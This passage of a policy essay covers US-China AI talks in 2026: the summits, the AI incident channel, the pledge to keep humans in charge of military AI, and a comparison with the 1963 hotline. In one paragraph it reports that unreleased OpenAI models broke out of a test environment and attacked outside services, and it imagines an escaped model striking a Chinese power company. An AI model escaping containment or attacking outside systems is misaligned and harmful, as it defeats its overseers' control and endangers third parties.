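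Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough, because Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort.

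### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to new talks on AI safety. Former American officials quoted in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) said such talks would help Washington understand China's progress and weaknesses. By September, the two sides had also discussed AI during trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

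When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November.

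Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would advance their dialogue on AI when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and let each side warn the other of serious incidents. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning.

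The presidents met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI must not launch major operations by itself. No written statement from the summit included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents or when they would take effect. News reports on the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place.

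The incident channel could still be useful. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services. If an American model escaped in the same way and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the accident for sabotage, particularly if both countries were preparing for MAIM. A quick warning could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it.

But the presidents' agreements would not reduce either country's fear of domination, because a state could keep humans in charge of every military decision and still use superintelligence to rule everyone else. They also did not slow the competition. Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military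 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, Trump repeated his September slogan, now worded "Whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

In early December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was not seeking to strangle China or change its regime. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that military officials from the two countries held talks in November on crisis communication and avoiding unsafe encounters, and that Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time in a year. Colby's assurance is of limited help, because China cannot check what a future American government with superintelligence would do.

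Small agreements can lead to larger ones. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. In August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. An AI treaty signed soon might have a similar gap, covering the large data centres that satellites can find but not the small or hidden ones.
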